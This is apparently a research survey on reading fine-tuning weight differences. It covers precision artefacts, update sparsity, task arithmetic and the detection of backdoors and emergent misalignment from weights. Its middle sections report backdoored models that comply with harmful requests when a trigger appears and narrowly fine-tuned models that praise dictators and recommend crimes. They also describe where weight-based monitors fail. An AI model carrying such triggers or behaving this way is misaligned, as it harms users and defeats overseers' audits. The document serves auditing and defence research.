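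Altaf mistakenly trained without a master copy of the weights in his first runs, and between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured the effect on Qwen2.5-0.5B at three learning rates. Without a master copy, 99% of the weights stayed unchanged at the lowest rate, 90% to 91% at ten times that rate, and 36% to 46% at a hundred times that rate. The share was nearly the same for imitation and DPO at each rate. Almost every weight changed when training used a master copy.

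Rounding when a model is saved can also make an update look sparse. Shiromani repeated the published DPO stage of OLMo 2, an open model with a billion weights, using a 32-bit master copy and two data orders. After he rounded the results to bf16, 47.8% and 47.9% of the weights were identical to the starting model's, compared with 47.9% in the released model. This rounding is therefore enough to explain the zeros in the released update.

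Rounding also adds many tiny singular values, which can make the same update look full-rank. Altaf simulated the rounding error for this DPO stage and found that only 13% of the update's singular values were larger than rounding could produce. For the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the share was 3%. Yet the threshold counts for these two updates were 91% and 92% of the maximum.

Storing weights in bf16 can also erase small edits. Altaf shrank the Qwen3-0.6B update uniformly, matching the size of Timber's edit, and bf16 storage erased 88% of the change. Before interpreting a weight difference, a researcher should count the entries that are exactly zero and find out whether the training program kept a higher-precision master copy of the weights.

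### Does reinforcement learning change only a small subnetwork?

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after such training, counting preference methods such as DPO as reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had not changed, compared with 6% to 15% after ordinary fine-tuning. The changes were spread over nearly all matrices, and their rank was more than 99% of the maximum. They concluded that reinforcement learning updates a small subnetwork and leaves the rest effectively untouched.

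A sparse update can have full rank. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal has full rank, although only 0.02% of its entries are nonzero.

Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001. Under this rule, a bf16 weight smaller than about 0.002 can move to the next value the format can represent and still count as unchanged. Their appendix reports that a much stricter tolerance lowers the share of weights counted as unchanged from 80.8% to 52.5% for one model trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. For another model, the share falls only from 68.5% to 68.1%.

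Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed tolerance with a test for identical bf16 values. Across newer models, reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged (36% to 92%) than ordinary fine-tuning did (0.6% to 18.8%), but most of the sparsity disappeared at a higher learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, examined single training steps in five models. About 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bf16 value after the step.

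Other evidence suggests that precision contributes to the sparsity. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured one 30-billion-weight model in several number formats and found weak sparsity in 32-bit weights, more in 16-bit formats and the most in 8-bit. Zhu and colleagues, and also Miahi and Belilovsky, cite *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) as finding that the sparsity mostly vanishes with 32-bit precision. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the share of unchanged weights falls as PPO training continues, as one would expect if small steps accumulate until they are large enough to change the stored weights.

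Precision does not fully explain why reinforcement learning changes fewer weights than ordinary fine-tuning, because both use the same format. Learning rates probably account for part of the difference, since reinforcement learning becomes unstable at rates that fine-tuning tolerates. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the training data. When they fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers, 91% of the weights stayed the same, whereas DPO on unfamiliar answers left only 7% to 8% unchanged. But they varied one factor at a time and took some of these models from public releases, so the training recipes may differ in other ways.

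Their strongest argument for a real subnetwork came from training it alone. They froze every weight that had not changed in a full run, repeated the training, and got a model that matched the first in 94.0% of its weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, a reinforcement learning method. Most of that agreement is guaranteed, because the frozen weights have the same values in both models. If these runs were as sparse as the released models, about a third of the trainable weights ended up different for DPO, and about two fifths for PRIME. The two models agreed completely at a tolerance of 0.0001, but at the learning rate used, a weight needs about 200 steps in the same direction to move that far. The models also scored about equally well, which is better evidence that the frozen weights did not need training.

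Mukherjee and colleagues also found that, in two runs with different seeds, 60.5% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, against 36.7% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues found a similar overlap above chance among five models trained from one base on different data, and argue that the pretrained weights make updates more likely to fall in certain regions.

Rounding could produce such an overlap without any steering. Suppose half of the base model's weights are small, and a run visibly changes 70% of them. The other half are large, and a run visibly changes 10% of them. Each run then visibly changes 40% of all weights. Even if the runs are otherwise independent, (0.5 × 0.7² + 0.5 × 0.1²) / 0.4 = 62.5% of the weights that change in one run also change in the other. Zhu and colleagues showed that the overlap disappears when they rotate the weights in a way that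 preserves the model's outputs. But a rotation also changes which weights are small, so this result fits both explanations. Comparing the overlap among weights of similar size would help distinguish the two explanations.

A small set of weights may still be enough for learning, even if nearly all of them move. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, tested this without using the outcome of training to choose the weights. They proved that the expected gradient gᵢ for a weight obeys

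|gᵢ| ≤ S√Fᵢ

where Fᵢ is the weight's entry on the diagonal of the Fisher matrix and S depends on the training signal. They then trained only the weights with the highest Fᵢ at the start of a reinforcement learning run on maths problems. With 0.1% of the weights, the model made 85% of the gain from full training, and with 5% it made 99%. Random sets of the same size did much worse. This supports a subnetwork that suffices for learning, which is a different claim from a subnetwork that contains all the changes.

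### How much a small update does

A sparse or small update can still change behaviour a great deal. Shiromani measures this with leverage, which uses the estimate of KL divergence from the Fisher matrix F:

leverage = (ΔᵀFΔ / ‖Δ‖²) / (average of the same ratio for random directions)

An update with a leverage of 1 changes the model's predictions as much as random noise of the same size. Because the estimated effect grows with the square of a change's size, an update with a leverage of 5,000 changes predictions as much as random noise about 71 times its size. The table gives his results for released models with seven or eight billion weights.

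| Training stage | Size relative to the weights | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Long stretches of pretraining | 37% to 38% | 0.8 to 0.95 |
| Instruction fine-tuning | 15% to 16% | 5.4 to 5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning from the base model | 0.06% to 0.15% | 388 to 1,508 |
| Reinforcement learning after DPO | 0.07% to 0.11% | 410 to 665 |
| DPO | 0.04% to 0.14% | 378 to 22,570 |

These differences partly reflect how far each stage moved the weights. In Shiromani's own runs, leverage usually fell as training went on. When he compared fine-tuning and DPO on Qwen2.5-0.5B at the same distance, about 0.1% of the weights' size, DPO had only two to four times as much leverage. Leverage also depended on the training recipe. Starting from the same OLMo 2 model and at equal distance, the published DPO recipe produced about five to six times the leverage of a plain one, mostly because of the combination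 of its loss and batch size. Training without a master copy of the weights lowered leverage by up to a factor of seven. High leverage therefore does not reliably identify preference training.

Shenfeld and colleagues studied why models forget old skills during fine-tuning. They similarly found that the size of the weight change, its sparsity and the rank of the gradients did not consistently predict how much a model forgot. KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, did predict forgetting consistently and explained 71% of its variation in their language models.

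### A difference between unrelated models

Altaf's checks also found a case where the subtraction used the wrong base model. The full weights of the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 1B have a cosine of 0.00 with those of its obvious parent, the main version of the published base model, so the two do not share their random starting values. The instruction-tuned model has a cosine of 0.995 with the last checkpoint of a separate training run, which the developers published only as a side branch. Altaf takes that checkpoint as the true parent, but has not confirmed the cause of the mismatch with the developers.

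The rank measures did not show that the models were unrelated. The difference between them had a stable rank of 0.077, close to the 0.080 of the real update and well below the 0.336 of noise. Adding the difference back to the wrong base does not expose the error either, because the result matches the instruction-tuned model exactly, as it would for any two models of the same shape.

The size of the difference is a better warning sign. Unrelated weights of equal length are about 1.41 times that length apart, while the real update was 9.8% of the length of the weights. But size alone can mislead after very long training. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B descends from its base model, yet the difference between their weights is 1.56 times as long as the base model's weights. The cosine between full weights is more reliable here. It was at least 0.99 for the seven released pairs of base and instruction-tuned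 models, and between 0.20 and 0.60 for three specialist models with much longer training.

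## Reading behaviour from a weight difference

The size and rank of an update do not show whether a model learned to use more emoji or to obey a secret password. Several methods try to use the weight difference to identify what the model learned, without the training data. They search for inputs that trigger a new behaviour, name the topic of the training, or label parts of the network with words.

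### Strong directions as alarms

Backdoors are hard to find in a model's activations because ordinary text does not contain the trigger. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) used a standard method to find the directions along which one backdoored model's activations varied most. These directions separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included ten.

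Their own method takes its directions from the weight difference:

1. In each layer, subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned weights for the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one in the attention layer and one in the feed-forward layer.
2. Keep the 20 strongest output directions of each difference, which gives 40 per layer.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine with any token's activation.
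4. Flag a new input if any token falls outside a recorded range.

Among n ordinary conversations, the newest is as likely as any other to have the lowest or highest value along a given direction, so it falls outside the range of the earlier ones with a probability of at most 2/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, this bound is 4%, and the measured rates were below 1%.

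Zhong and Raghunathan tested models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The method flagged at least 93% of triggered answers in eight of nine settings, which covered low-rank adapters, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In the ninth it flagged 67%. They attribute the lower rate to that model's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations and so widen the recorded ranges. When they repeated the run with rarer words, the share of flagged prompts rose from 27% to 53%, but the share of flagged answers rose only from 67% to 70%. Common words therefore explain at most part of the failure.

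None of these tests isolates the effect of the seed. For full fine-tuning, the averages cover 15 checkpoints per trigger type, but these come from only three runs, each saved at five stages and trained with its own trigger words. The results also depended on the training data. An earlier set of fully fine-tuned models, trained on poorer examples, often gave incoherent answers, and the method flagged 99%, 56% and 73% of triggered answers for the three trigger types. With better data, it flagged 100%, 100% and 93%.

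The strongest output directions hardly changed between seeds in Nikolich and colleagues' adapters, which gives some reason to expect the directions to recur. They may not be specific, though, because Altaf's swapped control shared them with the real preference runs.

The timing of the alarms raises the same doubt. The backdoors matured at about step 250 of training, but by step 100 the method flagged every triggered answer for two types of trigger and 71% to 85% for the third. It may be detecting that the model has seen an unusual string many times, regardless of what the string does. A different method responded this way to Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls, which contained the triggers but only normal answers.

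The evidence for a causal role is better. After a flag, the method can remove the activation's component along the flagged direction u:

a → a − (a·u)u

Zhong and Raghunathan tried this on a model trained to forget dangerous biological knowledge. The training had lowered its score on a multiple-choice test from 63.7% to 31.2%. Removing flagged directions raised the score to 39.7%, or to 56.2% with a more sensitive alarm that also flagged 8.5% of ordinary inputs. General knowledge scores hardly changed. The edit worked much less well on a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The edited model mentioned Harry Potter again but named the wrong author.

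### From alarms to descriptions

Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through each of three released assistants to find out what their developers had emphasized. They collected the conversations with the most extreme value on each direction, and another language model summarized ten of them in at most ten words. Emoji appeared in 26 summaries for Qwen, one for OLMo and two for Llama. On 50 prompts that invited emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The summary counts correctly identified Qwen as the most frequent emoji user but did not reflect the large gap between OLMo and Llama.

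The number of directions about a topic also did not reliably reflect how common that topic was in the training data. Political content made up 2% to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning examples and appeared in none of the summaries, while prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% and appeared in three. A label can also depend on how many examples the reader looks at. For one Llama direction, the two most extreme conversations in the sample were Chinese political texts, but the other eight included programming help, a question about Japanese grammar and a menu request.

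### Training a model to describe its own update

Goel and colleagues trained 4,760 rank-1 adapters for one base model, each on a different topic, such as the NBA or quantum mechanics, so they knew in advance what behaviour each weight difference encoded. An adapted model brings up its topic only if the prompt starts with a code containing the right three digits. Otherwise, training keeps its answers close to the base model's.

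They then trained one more adapter, φ, to report the topic. For each planted weight difference Δᵢ with topic yᵢ, they added both Δᵢ and φ to the base model and asked, "What topic were you trained on?" Training adjusted only φ, to minimize

average over i of −log p(yᵢ | question; θ_base + Δᵢ + φ)

The training set had 4,660 weight differences, and the other 100 were for testing. A judge model scored each answer from 1 (unrelated to the true topic) to 5 (nearly identical). Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 with φ and 1.21 without it. Clues from twenty ordinary questions led to a score of only 1.38 without the trigger, compared with 4.73 when the trigger was included. Across five base models, the method scored between 4.14 and 4.82.

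This is strong evidence of specificity, within limits. All the planted differences come from the same questions and training procedure, so each is a control for the others. A reporter that ignored Δᵢ would give unrelated answers and score close to 1. Indirect evidence also suggests that the readable content recurs between runs. Goel and colleagues retrained the 100 test topics at six higher ranks, up to 64, and the scores for Qwen3-4B stayed between 4.54 and 4.79. Each rank needed a new run, but they did not vary the seed alone.

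The method worked less reliably on unfamiliar kinds of weight difference:

| Test of the topic reporter | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapters, as in training | 4.76 | 4.82 |
| Full fine-tuning on a topic | 2.75 | 4.58 |
| Adapters trained on news stories | 1.25 | 1.08 |

The fully fine-tuned Qwen model had learned the behaviour despite the low score, since twenty questions with the trigger still gave 4.53. The news-story task was to recover the headline behind 100 invented articles. Each reporter had learned to read one kind of weight difference. The one trained on news-story adapters scored 4.22 and 4.56 on the two models, but did no better on hidden topics than asking the fine-tuned model directly.

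The method could not find the triggers either. Goel and colleagues trained reporters to give the three digits, and the reporters got 0 of 100 right on each of five models. An auditor could learn that a model has a hidden behaviour involving basketball without learning what triggers it.

### Reading the numbers or running the model

Goel and colleagues add the weight difference Δᵢ to the model and run it, rather than showing the difference to a reader as a list of numbers, so φ may be interpreting activations that Δᵢ changes. Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *From LoRA to Language* by trying to recover "skill documents", written instructions for a class of tasks, from adapters that encode them. They scored each attempt by the share of the document's key instructions it recovered, and repeated it with another skill's adapter as a control.

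| Method | Correct adapter | Wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|
| A network encodes the weights for a writer model | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Look up words and similar instructions from the weights | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Run the adapted model with a trained writer | 38.7% | 1.5% |

Without the control, the first two methods would look equally good. But the first produced documents that were just as good when it was given the wrong adapter, so it had learned what skill documents usually contain. Its encoder passed on only about one bit of information about the document, while identifying one of the 11,000 training skills takes about 13 bits.

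A trained network identified the skill from the weights, matching all 37 test adapters to the right document among 237 candidates. However, another network had generated these adapters directly from the documents, so they probably lack the noise that random starting matrices add to ordinary adapters. Adapters for different skills had an average cosine similarity of 0.88, far above the values for separately trained adapters. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) also predicts an adapter's attributes and performance from its weights. It first converts all factor pairs with the same product BA to one standard form, so that its predictions cannot depend on an arbitrary factorization.

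The adapters in the table came directly from documents. When Swadha and colleagues instead trained adapters only on answers that a document had shaped, even running the model helped little, and their trained writers recovered 1% to 2% of the document's instructions. An agent that compared the base and adapted models on real tasks did better. In a simulated household, the instructions it wrote gave a model 58% to 71% of the adapter's gain. But where the right behaviour was easy to guess, trial and error without the adapter worked equally well, so success at the task did not prove that the instructions came from the adapter.

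### When the label is right and the edit does nothing

A reading can correctly describe a component that the model does not need. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, fine-tuned the last six blocks of CLIP's image encoder. For each attention head, they computed the change in the product of the value and output matrices and kept the two strongest output directions of that change. CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so they could look for phrases that matched each direction. They counted a head as readable if a phrase from the task was among the ten chosen to describe a direction and matched it better than 99.9% of random directions would.

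On financial charts, 41 of 96 heads were readable. With two directions per head, fewer than one head would pass the random threshold by chance. Runs with three seeds gave 40, 41 and 43 readable heads, so the count is reproducible. In a placebo run on the same images with generic phrases as labels, no heads were readable, although the loss fell from 0.527 to 0.037. The reading is therefore specific to the wording of the labels. It may not reflect the ability to tell the charts apart, which the placebo run presumably also required.

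Liao and colleagues used two edits to find out what the changes do. Reversion restores one component to its pretrained weights and leaves the rest fine-tuned. Retention keeps the change in that component and reverts everything else. In the table, "attention" means the value and output matrices.

| Task | Readable heads | Points lost by reverting attention | Gain kept by attention alone | Points lost by reverting feed-forward layers | Gain kept by feed-forward layers alone |
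|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 41 of 96 | 0.0 | 81% | 1.4 | 99% |
| Flowers | 74 of 96 | 1.5 | 55% | 5.0 | 86% |
| Satellite images | 71 of 96 | 1.0 | 87% | 2.4 | 96% |
| Aircraft | 61 of 96 | 6.1 | 43% | 12.7 | 68% |
| Flowers, smaller model | 16 of 72 | 3.0 | 44% | 12.4 | 81% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on charts from 13.6% to 98.5%. Reverting the attention changes left accuracy at 98.5%, as if they had no effect, but keeping only those changes gave 82.2%. Liao and colleagues had predicted that attention alone would recover at most a quarter of the gain, but it recovered more than that on every task. The number of readable heads did not predict either result well. Flowers had the most readable heads, but attention alone kept less of the gain there than on charts.

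A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose the correct answer's score starts 1 below its best rival's, the attention changes add 2 and the feed-forward changes add 3. The correct answer then leads by 4 in the fine-tuned model, by 2 without the attention changes, and by 1 with only the attention changes. The model answers correctly in all three cases, so only the size of the lead shows that both components contribute. On charts, reverting the attention changes reduced the average lead from 7.6 to 6.1.

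Part of the recovery would occur with almost any set of weights. When Liao and colleagues kept an equal number of randomly chosen changes in each layer, they recovered 56% of the improvement in loss on charts, compared with 75% for the attention weights. The attention weights recovered more than any of the ten random sets on every task, so the location of a change matters, but it accounts for much less than the full 75%.

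They also removed the readable directions from models that kept only the attention changes. On charts, this eliminated 37 percentage points more of the recovered gain than removing random directions from the same heads did. The difference was 74 points on satellite images and 8 to 18 on the other three tasks. It's hard to attribute all of this loss to removing what fine-tuning added, because in a similar edit of the full chart model, the weights along a removed direction were on average 28 times as large as the part that fine-tuning had added. That edit therefore mostly deleted pretrained content. The random control may also be too weak. Each head in the larger model can write to only 64 of 1,024 dimensions, so a direction drawn from the whole space would mostly miss what the head writes.

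The same gap between finding and editing appears with facts in language models. A method called causal tracing locates a fact by damaging the input and checking which internal activations restore the right answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), cited by Liao and colleagues, found in *Does localization inform editing?* that these locations did not reliably predict where editing the fact would succeed. Someone who plans to edit a component therefore needs to test the edit itself, even if the component's label is convincing.

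### Do emergently misaligned models converge?

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that follows from narrow fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answers to unrelated questions. Most of the effect disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. Later studies produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. If such different data led to the same internal change, someone examining a model's weights could look for that change in any model.

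Two studies from 2025 reported this kind of convergence. Arturi and colleagues found shared subspaces in the weights of emergently misaligned models. Soligo and colleagues subtracted each model's average activation on good answers from its average on misaligned ones. The resulting directions were similar across models trained on different data, with most cosine similarities above 0.8.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) repeated the activation comparison with a wider range of data. They included a harmless dataset in which the model claims to have odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, and rewrote some datasets as programming tasks without changing their content.

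| Training data compared | Base model | Average cosine of directions |
|---|---|---|
| Medical and financial advice | OLMo | 0.77 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | OLMo | −0.04 |
| Financial advice and insecure code | OLMo | 0.18 |
| Medical advice and odd tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Medical advice and the same advice as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Medical advice and odd tastes as code | Qwen | −0.12 |

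The format of the data mattered more than its subject. Directions from medical advice and odd tastes, which have little in common except that both are conversations, agreed better than directions from the same medical advice in two formats. Changing the format also roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers on average, which may have made the estimated direction noisier and would then lower the cosine. Noise is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement, because when Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from the medical model, misalignment rose, while removing the medical model's own direction reduced it.

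The training method may also matter. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared the shift in activations from fine-tuning with a direction for a misaligned persona. The cosine similarity between the two fell from 0.17 as the adapter's rank rose, reaching −0.10 under full fine-tuning. A random direction gives about 0. These values come from one seed, but if they replicate, results from low-rank adapters may not apply to full fine-tuning.

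### Shared heads and an older direction

Similar directions could still come from different parts of the network. Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared attention heads in three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B, one each for medical, financial and sports advice (*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, 2026). They copied the output of one fine-tuned head at a time into the base model and measured how far this moved the base model's activations towards the misalignment direction. The same three heads ranked in the top five of 368 for all three fine-tunes.

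They then restored the base outputs of the top five heads in each model and compared the result with the result for ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Model | Misaligned answers | With base outputs in top five heads | With base outputs in random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly contribute to misalignment in these models, although the test used only nine prompts. Their outputs were also partly interchangeable between models, since moving the three shared heads' outputs from one model to another restored 59% to 119% of their original effect on the preference for misaligned answers. But each dataset had only one run, and the answers that defined the directions all came from the medical model, which could make the three models look more alike.

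Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the common structure in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model read the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in its activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four topics. The overlap between topics was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.80, so a large overlap is not unique to misalignment. However, most of the shared persona subspace lay outside the style subspace.

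When Nadaf removed this subspace from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, and removing a random subspace changed nothing. Adding the subspace's content to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. Together these results are good evidence that the subspace can cause the behaviour. However, the model in the first experiment also failed to learn the narrow bad advice, which weakens that result because the removal may have blocked the training as a whole.

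Applying the same projection to the weight gradients had no effect. The rate was 26.6% with the subspace removed from every gradient and 26.7% without the removal. Three edits to the finished weights also failed to remove the tendency. Many different weight changes can move activations in the same direction, so blocking one may still leave others that have the same effect. A direction in the activations that controls a behaviour therefore may not provide a workable way to edit the weights.

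### What a shared base or adapter seed could explain

All these comparisons are between models fine-tuned from the same base, so some similarity is inherited. The attention heads keep their positions and much of their function. If a misalignment direction already exists in the base, as Nadaf found, several fine-tunes can use it without making similar changes to the weights. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also found that activations from before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. But a common base cannot by itself explain why the fine-tunes on medical and financial advice are similar while those on medical advice and code are not, because Li and colleagues compared all three on the same OLMo model.

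A shared adapter seed is a bigger problem when the evidence is similarity between weights. If the starting matrix A barely moves during training, two adapters with the same seed will have almost the same input subspace, even if one learned to give bad medical advice and the other to write recipes. Shared weight subspaces, the kind of evidence Arturi and colleagues use, are therefore convincing only if the adapters had different starting matrices or if harmless adapters with the same seed overlap much less. A shared seed has less effect on output directions and the full product BA.

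Activation directions seem less vulnerable to this problem, because the brain-encoding adapters agreed far better in their activations than in their weights. Still, a cosine of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice is hard to interpret without reruns. If two medical runs with different seeds also agree at about 0.8, the two kinds of advice have practically the same direction, but if the medical runs agree at 0.99, the difference between the datasets is real. Comparisons of attention heads need reruns too, since a second medical run might share only three of its top five heads with the first.

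## Editing behaviour by adding or subtracting weight differences

Researchers can test whether a weight difference causes a behaviour by adding it to a model, or subtracting it, and seeing what the model then does. Ilharco and colleagues called this task arithmetic and defined three operations:

- Addition: θ + λ(Δ₁ + Δ₂) should do well on both tasks.
- Negation: θ − λΔ should do badly on the task that Δ came from.
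- Analogy: if A is to B as C is to D, then θ + λ(Δ_C + Δ_B − Δ_A) should do well on D without any training on it.

They tried values of the scale λ from 0 to 1, usually in steps of 0.05 or 0.1, and picked one on validation data. Each reported model is therefore the best of a small set of candidates.

### The first experiments

To test negation, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image tasks, such as recognizing car models or house numbers, and subtracted each task vector from the pretrained model. They used the largest λ that preserved at least 95% of the model's accuracy on ImageNet. The table gives averages for the largest of their three models.

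| Model | Accuracy on the target task | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Random vector added | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Trained to raise the loss on the task | 3.9% | 16.3% |

The random vector had the same length as the task vector in every layer, and both edits reduced ImageNet accuracy by the same amount. General damage therefore cannot explain why the task vector edit lowered accuracy on the target task by 46 points and the random edit lowered it by only 4.

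The evidence from language models is weaker. Subtracting the toxicity vector from GPT-2 Large raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) from 16.4 to 16.9, while subtracting the random vector left it at 16.4. Because the random vector did no measurable damage, it does not show how damage alone would affect toxicity. In GPT-2 Small, toxic outputs fell from 3.7% to 2.5% with the toxicity vector and to 3.2% with the random one. Each model produced 1,000 outputs, so the difference between 25 and 32 toxic outputs could easily be due to chance.

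Negation also worked better on tasks where fine-tuning had raised accuracy a lot. Ilharco and colleagues therefore expect that a behaviour the model already shows strongly will be hard to remove, because further training on it gives no clear direction to reverse.

Models made by adding two image task vectors averaged 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate fine-tuned models. With all eight vectors available, the best combination reached 91.2%, compared with 99.4% for one model trained on all eight tasks together. Combining pairs of T5 models that other people had fine-tuned and published gave 96.7%.

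Analogies gave smaller gains in most tests. When classifying restaurant reviews without labels, combining a vector from labelled product reviews with two vectors from unlabelled text raised T5-base's accuracy from 92.3% to 93.0%. Training on labelled restaurant reviews gave 93.4%. In another test, CLIP's accuracy at recognizing pictures of kings rose from 0% to 100% after training only on queens, men and women. But the correct label for all four groups was "something", chosen so that the model would start near zero. The queen vector alone may have taught the model to answer "something" for anyone with a crown, so testing that vector by itself would be a useful control.

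Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, with the highest cosines between similar tasks, such as two kinds of digit recognition. They suggested that this allows the vectors to be added with little interference. Higher learning rates hurt the combined models more than the individual ones. To test the effect of the seed, they fine-tuned five models on handwritten digits and five on satellite images, then combined each digit model with each satellite model. Accuracy hardly varied across the 25 pairs. Both were easy image tasks, and they noted that language tasks might vary more.

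### Why effects can add, and where they stop adding

Let f(θ) be one output of a model on one input, such as the score it gives to an answer. For a small change,

f(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f·Δ

where ∇f is the gradient of the output at the base model θ₀. In this approximation, the effect of Δ₁ + Δ₂ is the effect of Δ₁ plus the effect of Δ₂, and subtracting Δ exactly reverses the effect of adding it. The next term in the expansion breaks both rules. If H is the Hessian of the output (not of the loss, as in earlier formulas), then

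f(θ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂) ≈ f(θ₀) + (effect of Δ₁) + (effect of Δ₂) + Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂

The cross term Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂ is the interaction between the two edits.

Suppose a model has two weights and the output f = w₁w₂, starting from (1, 1), where f = 1. The edits Δ₁ = (0.1, 0) and Δ₂ = (0, 0.1) each raise the output to 1.1 alone. Together they raise it to 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, which is 0.01 more than the 1.20 we would get if their effects simply added. The Hessian H has zeros on its diagonal and ones elsewhere, so the cross term Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂ is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which accounts for the excess. If the edits are ten times larger, each raises the output to 2 alone, but together they raise it to 4 instead of 3. The interaction is then as large as the effect of one edit, compared with a tenth of it for the smaller edits.

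Δ₁ and Δ₂ are perpendicular here but still interact. Applying Δ₁ twice gives 1.2 × 1 = 1.2 with no interaction, even though the cosine between the two edits is 1. The angle between two task vectors therefore does not determine whether their effects add. Subtracting a weight difference also may not change the output by the same amount as adding it. Adding (1, 1) to the weights raises the output from 1 to 4, while subtracting it lowers the output from 1 to 0.

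A smaller λ helps because each edit's first-order effect scales with λ, while the cross term scales with λ². At λ = 0.3, the first-order effects are 30% of their size at λ = 1, and the cross term is 9%. Ilharco and colleagues found that values between 0.3 and 0.5 were close to optimal for many combinations.

*Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) gives an example from models that control robots. Adding the mean of two task vectors to a model already fine-tuned on a group of tasks left success rates of 90% and 100% on the two tasks. Adding their sum, which is twice as long, left 0% and 5%. The result also depended on the starting model, since adding the same mean to the base model gave 0% on both tasks, although adding a single vector gave 95% on that vector's task.

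The interaction also appears if one compares adding task vectors with training on both tasks together. After one step of gradient descent on all the data for task A, the task vector is −ηg_A, where η is the learning rate and g_A the gradient. Adding the vectors for A and B gives −η(g_A + g_B), which is exactly one step of joint training, as *Model Merging* (2026) points out. After two steps, joint training and the sum of the separate vectors differ by

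η²(H_A g_B + H_B g_A)

where H_A and H_B are the Hessians of the two losses. The same two terms make the order of batches matter within a single run, and training the tasks separately leaves them out. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) extends this comparison to longer training, where gradient mismatches from earlier steps accumulate along with the curvature terms. This helps explain why task vectors from short fine-tuning often combine better, even though each is worse at its own task.

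### Training in the tangent space

If fine-tuning stayed within the range of the linear approximation, that would explain task arithmetic. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this on the same eight image tasks. They replaced CLIP with its linear approximation at the pretrained weights,

f_lin(x; θ₀ + Δ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·Δ

and inserted the ordinary task vectors. Accuracy on single tasks fell well below that of the real fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning had left the linear range. They then trained the linear model directly, choosing Δ to make f_lin fit the task. This is tangent-space fine-tuning. The table gives the results for their smallest model.

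| Model and task vectors | Accuracy after adding all eight | Share of single-task accuracy kept | Target accuracy after subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, ordinary vectors | 71.4% | 76.5% | 24.0% |
| Linear model, ordinary vectors | 57.1% | 81.9% | 14.8% |
| Linear model, vectors trained in it | 76.5% | 85.4% | 10.9% |

ImageNet accuracy after subtraction was between 60% and 61% in every row. The linear model has no cross term, which is consistent with the larger shares it keeps. Its advantage in addition shrank from 5.1 points to 3.4 in the largest model. Training and running the linear model takes more compute by a constant factor. The resulting vectors are meant for that model, so this method does not improve edits made with existing fine-tuned models.

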